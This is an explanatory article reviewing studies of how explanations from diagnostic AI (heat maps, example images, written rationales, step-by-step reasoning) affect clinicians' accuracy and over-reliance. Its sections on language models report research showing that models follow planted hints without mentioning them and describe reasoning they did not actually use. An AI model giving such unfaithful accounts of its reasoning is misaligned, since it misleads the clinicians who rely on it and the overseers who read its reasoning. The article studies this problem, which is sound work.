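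The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Source of the advice | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

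Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model's advice and a heat map than with no model. The advice alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so the heat map added at most 1.5. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding a heat map reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. If clinicians had used the maps to tell biased advice from sound advice, their accuracy with the two kinds of model should have moved much closer together, but the gap shrank only from 14.2 points to 13.5.

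A heat map will rarely be more likely to help than it was here, because the model had one simple fault and the map showed it. But as Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees ribs and vertebrae highlighted on the map must recognise bone density as a sign of age and work out that the patient's age produced the rating. She could also reasonably decide that the map was misleading but the rating was sound.

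A non-significant result leaves room for a modest benefit. But even if the 2.2 points are real, four-fifths of the harm remained.

### Four kinds of explanation for skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. They collected their data in 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the final article in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin with the help of a model's prediction and its stated confidence. Some participants, chosen at random, saw nothing else. The others also saw one of three explanations:

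- a heat map made with Grad-CAM
- three similar photographs from the model's training images
- a *written rationale*, which is a set of reasons in sentences, here composed by OpenAI's GPT-4V.

The similar photographs and written rationales could hardly help anyone spot a mistake. The software chose photographs with the same label as the prediction, so a wrong prediction of melanoma came with three pictures of melanoma. GPT-4V was instructed to explain the model's diagnosis, so it gave justifications for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. It was also told to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

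In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether a spot was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model was right on ten of the 12 photographs, and its advice raised people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. They mistook fewer moles for melanoma, which raised their accuracy on moles by 11.1 percentage points, but their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

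In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. On average, the model was right on 9.5 of the 12 photographs. The table shows the change in each group's accuracy with the model, in percentage points, counting only first-choice diagnoses.

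| Explanation | Lay people, all advice | Lay people, right advice | Lay people, wrong advice | Physicians, all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar cases | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Written rationales helped lay people most when the model was right, but also did the most harm when it was wrong. Lay people still did best overall with written rationales, because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong.

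The differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of heat maps or similar cases from that of plain advice. Even written rationales made no significant difference when the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately. But written rationales significantly widened the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, so people's accuracy depended more on whether the model was right.

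Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the model was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained roughly 11 points more from a written rationale than from a heat map, and about 9 points more than from similar cases. They apparently found a poor explanation more convincing in writing than as images.

### Physicians who rejected right advice too

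The physicians' gains were in the opposite order. The trade news site HospiMedica reported in *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* that clinicians "performed best when shown only the model prediction without an explanation". This is correct for the averages, but the differences may be due to chance. Physicians with written rationales gained 8.1 points less than those with plain advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. The p-value is 0.268 in the main text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, and neither is significant.

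Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because it changed their accuracy by no more than about two points whichever explanation they saw. But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, since their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the model. They had only a photograph to work from, with no history or examination. Each physician saw two or three photographs with wrong advice, which makes roughly 95 judgements for each kind of explanation. Only about 11 of these would have been right without the model. Even if wrong advice had overturned all 11, accuracy would have fallen by only 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

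Accuracy also misses a common kind of over-reliance. If a physician mistakes eczema for psoriasis, then changes her answer to Lyme disease after seeing the model's diagnosis, her accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues could better test resistance to wrong advice by counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

The physicians' final scores suggest that they didn't use much of the model's correct advice. The model was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the physicians' first choice was right only about 33% of the time. Their three diagnoses included the right one in about 60% of cases, so many physicians seem to have added the model's answer to their list without putting it first. A doctor this reluctant to follow a model will avoid some of its mistakes even if she can't recognise them.

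The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence that experience matters than the one with lay people, who had a different and easier task. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

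Half the participants judged each photograph alone and then again with the model's advice. The other half saw the advice immediately and then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, partly because of a separate measure of *deference*. They called participants deferential if they were wrong on every photograph the model got wrong. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written rationales.

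This measure doesn't work well when people are usually wrong. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of being wrong on both photographs with wrong advice, and so of being counted as deferential. For a lay person who also ignored the model but was right 70% of the time, the chance would be only 9%. The measure therefore makes less skilled people look more deferential, which may explain part of the researchers' finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

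### When more agreement helps

The lay people's results resemble an influential early finding from outside medicine. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People did better with the model than alone. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve their performance further.

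*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the view that explanations help only when the model outperforms people working alone. If the model is good enough, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise accuracy, even if the explanation doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong. An experiment with a strong model can therefore make an explanation look informative when it only persuades people to follow the advice.

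The figures from the skin experiment show roughly how good a model has to be. Compared with plain advice, a written rationale gained lay people 4.8 extra points when the model was right and cost them 6.5 extra points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other models, the rationale would help overall only when

share of right advice > 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 58%

The model in that experiment was right on 83% of the photographs, well above the limit, but a model can fall below it in practice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), a network that had performed well in the laboratory was right on only 12 of 21 (57%) X-ray examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital. Nine of the 21 patients had something wrong, so calling every examination normal would have been just as accurate.

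Rainey and colleagues showed 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones three of these examinations each. Participants first judged each image without help, then with a heat map, and finally learned the model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the model was wrong or, among students, when the patient had an abnormality. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study, which was sensible given how often the system was mistaken.

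The heat map always came before the diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether a map improves on a diagnosis alone. Each participant also had more time and another look at the image before answering again, which could have changed some answers even if the map was useless.

Newer models are more accurate, so explanations that make experts more likely to agree with them should help more often, though not when the model's advice about a patient is wrong.

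### Marks that an expert can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can do more than increase agreement if it helps the expert check the model's answer. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task. Paying people for correct answers also reduced it. Explanations didn't help on hard tasks, where they were as complex as the problem.

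Bleeding inside the skull, like a broken rib, is fairly easy to check once a model has marked the place. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 doctors and medical trainees in ten countries judge head CT scans from 50 patients. Each participant saw every patient in three separate sessions, once without the model, once with its prediction and once with its prediction marked on the scan. The order was random, and the study could compare the same reader's judgements of the same scan with and without the marks.

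The marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. They should help most on these scans because they show readers where to look for a small bleed they would otherwise have missed. They can help much less when the model misses a bleed, because it then has nothing to mark. The marked advice didn't make readers faster, probably in part because checking the marks took time.

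The researchers also found that rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a blog post about the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that 80% of the advice was correct. At that rate, readers who reject a tenth of the correct advice make eight errors per 100 scans. They would have to accept 40% of the wrong advice to make as many errors from over-reliance. The difference therefore partly reflects how often the model was right.

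Yesil also reports that right advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. But this compares marked advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. The lower under-reliance is better evidence for the marks, though it could partly come from readers agreeing with the model more often. To show that marks help readers tell right advice from wrong, researchers would also have to find that over-reliance didn't rise.

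The form of the explanation may matter too. *Local* explanations concern the case in front of the expert, while *global* ones describe how the model works in general. Kraft and colleagues describe a study by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists saw either local explanations that pointed to features of the image or global ones based on prototypes. Those who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the model's advice, and they were largely unaware of this influence. A radiologist can check a feature on the scan more directly than she can judge whether her patient resembles a typical case. But a radiologist who is more receptive without noticing it may also be easier to persuade when the model is wrong.

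Kraft and colleagues tested explanations with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. The scorers look for *arousals*, brief disturbances of sleep that appear in the recorded brain waves, and doctors use the number of arousals to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each scorer worked through about 12 hours of recordings, sometimes without help, sometimes with the model's advice alone and sometimes with the advice and an explanation. The explanation showed the model's confidence, its threshold for marking an event, and which signals had contributed most in the surrounding minute. The scorers used the advice either from the start or to check their finished work.

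When the scorers used advice to check their work, explained advice improved their median performance at finding individual arousals by about 30% compared with plain advice, but it also took them longer. Most preferred to have the advice from the start, which was faster, although using it as a later check gave better counts of arousals. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

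In this task, too, scorers can check the model's advice by looking at the brain waves where it marked an event. But the study had only eight participants, and the explained version contained several kinds of information, any of which might have produced the benefit. The clear advantage over unaided scorers also appeared when the researchers measured everyone against the clinical standard used to train the model. A scorer whose scoring moves closer to the model's will tend to do better on that standard, even where another laboratory would disagree with the standard.

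### Beginners and specialists

Less experienced doctors seem to gain the most from explained advice when it is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. The non-radiologists benefited considerably from correct advice with an explanation, but the radiologists did not benefit significantly.

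The radiologists were already highly accurate on most of the cases, so they had little room to improve. A similar limit applied in the skin experiment, where the primary care physicians had little room to get worse. The analysis of radiologists also covered only six cases per participant and fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a small benefit to specialists. Because it looked only at correct advice, it can't show whether explanations would have protected anyone from wrong advice.

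A test on specialists with more room to improve gave a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not significant, and some of it could have come from seeing the same scan again, since the heat map always came last.

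Beginners are also in more danger of accepting a bad explanation, because they have less knowledge with which to reject it. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians, about half of whom had finished their medical training. Their software reads a child's medical record, underlines sentences that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it finds. Each clinician judged two children with the software and two without it.

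| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, correct | 68.75% | 0% |
| Trained clinicians, correct | 56.25% | 66.67% |

The 0% is weak evidence because only about ten of the 42 decisions made with the software involved wrong advice, all concerning the same two children. The trained clinicians did better when the software was wrong than when it was right, which probably reflects chance or easier cases. The researchers also compared only the complete software with no software, so the results can't show whether the trainees followed the suggested diagnosis or found the underlined sentences convincing.

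A clinician could check whether each sentence matched its criterion, just as they could check the size and edge of a lung nodule, but neither check would settle the diagnosis. For instance, a child may avoid others because of poor hearing.

### Confidence without better judgement

Explanations can change how experts feel about their decisions without improving them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by Chanda and colleagues (2024), reports that dermatologists' trust and confidence rose when they received explanations like those a colleague might give. Xu and colleagues cite it as consistent with their finding that the kind of explanation made no significant difference to final accuracy.

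The physicians in the skin experiment became significantly more confident with heat maps and written rationales, by about 3 points each, but not with plain advice. Yet those with plain advice improved most in accuracy, on average. Leroy and colleagues similarly found that clinicians were highly confident whether the autism software was right or wrong.

Written rationales may have made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With the model's advice and rationales, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model. This could help a doctor decide when to seek a second opinion. However, because the comparison is with no model, the advice alone may have produced some of the improvement.

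A hospital that asks its doctors which explanation they like best may therefore choose one that reassures them without improving their diagnoses. In an experiment rated among the most rigorous in the 2026 review, 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to two methods for highlighting important areas. The participants, who weren't medical experts, reported better understanding and more trust, but trust is useful only if the model is reliable. Averages can also hide differences between doctors. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who used prototypes to estimate fetal age from images varied in how much they trusted and relied on the model and in how well they performed.

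Most of these experiments used images, so there is less evidence about lists of features and their weights. One way to test whether doctors use such a list is to give them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment that shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases but left the recommended insulin dose unchanged. The clinicians didn't know that the reasons were false. Ten cases are too few to show whether the list helps, but a larger experiment could test whether real reasons affect doctors differently from false ones. If doctors accepted a dose equally often with either, the list would not be helping them judge it.

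## Written explanations from language models

Unlike a heat map, a language model can give reasons in words. For the man with the cough and fever, it might write that the haze at the base of his left lung and his high temperature suggest pneumonia. This reads like a note from a colleague, but the model generates the reasons the same way it generates the diagnosis, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are what led to the diagnosis.

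### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates each from all the text so far, including the case, the instructions and its own earlier output. If it gives the diagnosis before the reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis. They only justify it afterwards, and the model can justify a wrong diagnosis just as fluently.

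In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes out steps before it gives a diagnosis. The steps can affect the diagnosis because the model uses them as input, and they often make answers more accurate. But the model also has the whole case as input, so the diagnosis may depend on details that don't appear in the steps.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, trace the mismatch to the way these models work. A network carries out many calculations at once, while a text can follow only one line of argument. A model may also have several routes to the same answer. If researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's written reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answers 12. Researchers also followed the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. It partly relied on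 something like a lookup table for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful rationale must include the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but it does not have to list every calculation. Researchers often assume that chain-of-thought reasoning meets this standard. Among 1,000 recent papers on the technique, Barez and colleagues identified 35 on medical AI, and 14 of these relied on the written steps as an account of how the model worked.

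The doctor may not see the model's original reasoning steps. Many products show only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, as Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*.

### Hints that decide the answer

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they change the question and see whether the answer changes. In a 2023 test, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Later tests planted an answer in the question. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

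*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to medicine, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and three leading models of 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moving the right answer to a fixed position now made little difference. When the researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, however, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time (51%) and those of the other two almost never did, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

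A doctor may unintentionally give a similar hint if she ends her description of a case with "probably a pulmonary embolism". Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit statements of the answer, so the effect of a suspicion could be much smaller. But if the model does follow the hint, its answer repeats her own opinion with reasons added, and she would be wrong to count it as independent support.

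*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such tests exaggerate the problem, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair point when the hint played a minor part. In the medical test, though, wrong hints changed between 72% and 82% of the models' answers. When a hint changes the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out what the doctor most needs to know.

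Models trained to reason at length seem to mention hints more often. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. The figure in the other test was 39%, which shows how much the result depends on the set-up. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

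### Removing the reasons

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on their stated reasons. Each model gave up to five reasons per question and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

This figure has an innocent explanation. One exam question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which all point to a rare disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A good doctor would still make the diagnosis if the words "silver hair" were removed, but she may still use that detail when it is there. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time can't show how several reasons work together.

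All three models became slightly less accurate after the removals, so the removals must have spoiled more answers than they corrected. The researchers nevertheless report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and they take this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. They counted corrected answers as a share of the wrong ones and spoiled answers as a share of the right ones. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers, so correcting two or three of them produced a high rate.

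Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 exam questions with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini's answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features but changed when they removed the heart defect. Bolla and colleagues therefore class the heart defect as a real reason for the answer and the facial features as a rationalisation.

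In this test, removing the cited concepts changed the answer less often when it was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues warn that a right answer may come from a shortcut. But a model also changes its answer more easily when it is unsure, whether or not its stated reasons are faithful. A model that guessed at random among five options would change its answer after about 80% of removals, so its explanations would look very faithful. Both tests therefore measure how sure the model is of its answer as well as how faithful its reasons are.

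Information that affects the answer but is missing from the explanation is stronger evidence of a problem. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each piece of information influences a model's answers with how often its explanations mention it. On one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations left out the most influential piece of information 84% of the time but always mentioned the physical examination, which had almost no effect. GPT-4o's explanations for the same question were more faithful. One question can't show how common such omissions are, but it does show that an explanation can list true and relevant findings and still mislead a reader about what influenced the answer.

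Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current testing and notes that nobody has run the removal test on free-text answers or on cases that develop over time.

### An experiment with 101 radiologists

Even an unfaithful rationale could help a doctor if it gave her something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis without a list of options.

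The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without a model. The other three saw advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

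| Group | Radiologists | Cases in which GPT-4 was right | Gain in accuracy over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 24 | | |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list | 30 | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The radiologists who saw reasoning also did better than those who saw a single diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and those who saw a list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). When the researchers adjusted for experience and similar differences between the radiologists, the advantage over working without a model remained, but the advantages over the other two formats were no longer significant at the 5% level.

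The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning had the best results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but it is much less clear whether these radiologists caught more errors.

### Did the reasoning help them catch errors?

Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got one more case in 20 right than when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so this could have added up to 4.5 percentage points to their accuracy. The actual effect was probably smaller, because some radiologists would have diagnosed that case correctly anyway.

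To separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with a list, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without the model. Reasoning had no significant effect, but this result is not conclusive. Accuracy near 95% leaves little room for improvement, and they point out that the selection removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

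They also ran a regression on all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a single diagnosis. However, GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in different formats, and the regression did not adjust for some mistakes being easier to spot than others.

How often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 is a more direct test.

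| GPT-4's advice | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4's advice 30.4% of the time when it showed its reasoning and 30.6% of the time when it gave a single diagnosis. This suggests that the reasoning did not help them catch errors. But GPT-4 made only four mistakes in one format and five in the other, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

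Wrong reasoning also rarely led the radiologists to reject a correct diagnosis. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with wrong reasoning, while the single-diagnosis group accepted 81.2% of correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation. This helped their accuracy, but it suggests that they either judged the diagnosis itself or accepted it without checking.

Reasoning looks much safer than a ranked list. Radiologists who saw a list gave GPT-4's first diagnosis in 80.0% of cases where both it and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. This can't be the only reason, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The list may also have contained more tempting mistakes, since GPT-4 got some cases wrong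 in this format that it got right in the others.

A hospital choosing between these three prompts still has reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning, because better advice and better use of it both help patients, but it should not expect the reasoning to protect patients when the model is wrong. GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups of radiologists, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, so the choice of format may matter less with them.

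### Visible reasoning and deference

Lack and colleagues go further and argue that developers should stop offering doctors reasons of this kind. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. Visible reasoning resembles a person thinking a problem through, so readers come to treat the model as capable of judgement. If they also believe that it knows more than they do, they defer to it. Its opinion may then replace their own weighing of the evidence, when it should only add to it. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

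They propose that doctors judge a model as they judge a drug, by trials of whether it helps patients, even if nobody fully understands how it works. They add that faithful reasoning would not solve the problem, because a doctor given an accurate account of how a model went wrong may still accept its answer. Such an account could expose an obviously bad reason, but when heat maps showed hospital clinicians that a model was relying on signs of age, most of the harm from its advice remained.

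The radiologists' behaviour only partly supports this argument. Reasoning made them more willing to accept a correct diagnosis that came with faulty reasons, but no more willing than plain advice did to accept a wrong diagnosis. The evidence is stronger for people who cannot check an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), both step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer made participants more likely to accept a model's answer, right or wrong. Written rationales had a similar effect on the lay people who judged photographs of skin.

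### Explanations compared with source evidence

A model can also show the documents behind its answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared source documents with written explanations in a fact-checking experiment. In it, 208 lay people assessed eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. Half its verdicts were wrong. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the level of certainty, and a third read neither. Everyone could click to open two source documents. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

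| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The written reasons did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but people who had them opened fewer documents. They seem to have read the reasons instead of some of the documents, and this made their decisions neither better nor worse. Reading less could do more harm with a more persuasive text or a harder task.

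Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents prevented the over-reliance that explanations have caused in other experiments. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The participants also weren't experts, and the two documents were short and relevant, whereas a doctor's evidence may be a thick file or an 80-page guideline.

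The experiment does show the value of making evidence easy to open. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. In an earlier study, where the sources were links to outside websites, people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

A model's references protect a reader only if she opens them and compares them with its claims. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in a model's answer to the supporting evidence. The links made its 26 participants trust the model less, but did not significantly reduce how much they relied on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research which found that citations can raise people's trust even when the cited source gives the answer little support.

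### What a doctor can check in a rationale

Suppose a language model explains its diagnosis of pneumonia by citing a temperature of 39°C, the haze at the base of the left lung and a guideline on chest infections. The doctor can look up the temperature, examine the haze again and read the guideline. She can also look for omissions. The explanation may leave out that last year's X-ray shows the same haze, or that an old scar would look similar. She needs the patient's record and her own knowledge to make these checks. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that readers can hardly verify such explanations without outside sources.

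If she finds that the patient never had a fever, she should look at the case again but not reject the diagnosis for that reason alone, because GPT-4 gave the radiologists several right diagnoses with wrong explanations. A rationale that passes every check doesn't prove the diagnosis either, because a model that was wrong could have cited the same true findings.

A model's written rationale is most useful when it leads a clinician to something she had missed, such as a low oxygen level in the nurse's notes. She can then weigh that finding herself, and it no longer matters whether the model used it to reach its advice.

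She can't tell from the text whether the fever and the haze determined the model's answer. The model may have diagnosed pneumonia because the referral letter suggested it. In that case, its agreement with the letter would not be a second opinion, even if every sentence of the rationale were true. She could enter the case again without the letter. A different diagnosis would suggest that the letter had mattered, although models also change their answers by chance. The models that Bolla and colleagues tested gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of repeated runs, depending on the model. If the model still diagnoses pneumonia, she has an opinion that does not depend on the letter.

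## The order of judgement and other ways to keep experts thinking

A doctor can leave the referral letter out of what she enters so that its opinion doesn't influence the model's answer. She also has to finish her own reading before she sees the model's advice if she doesn't want the advice to influence it. In an *expert-first* workflow, she commits to a judgement, sees the advice and then decides whether to change her mind. In a *model-first* workflow, she sees the advice from the start.

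A doctor who records her own judgement before seeing the model's result preserves evidence that she can't recover later. Suppose she writes down that a lung nodule looks suspicious, and the model then rates it as benign. The disagreement gives her a reason to look again. If she had seen the model's result first, she might never have noticed the feature that worried her. A hospital also needs these written first readings to work out how much the model adds to what its doctors already see.

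But committing to a judgement first can also make a mistake harder to correct. A doctor who has written "old scar" may defend that diagnosis when the model reports pneumonia. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on judging before and after seeing the advice. People who saw the advice first were faster and more confident, but they anchored on it more. Radiologists who judged first made less use of the advice, even when the model was more accurate than they were. In another experiment, people who judged first were 65% more likely to revise their answers, but the order made no significant difference to accuracy. Xu and colleagues found no significant effect of order on accuracy in their skin experiments either. Researchers have also used mock jurors to study whether reading a scan both before and after seeing the advice helps protect radiologists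 in court when they make a mistake.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, the same cases Goh and colleagues had used. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case and then combine its opinion with the physician's in a table. The table showed where the two agreed and disagreed, and listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with the model.

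In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into GPT-4 at the start and could ask for the joint table later. In the expert-first group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary reference sources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis and the table, and kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-first group, before the advice | 75% | |
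| Expert-first group, final answers | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| Model-first group | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | |

Physicians did better with the model in either order. The model-first group scored three points higher than the expert-first group, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of expert-first to 7.6 in favour of model-first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. Physicians who judged first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was significant only when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which widened it to a minute and a half.

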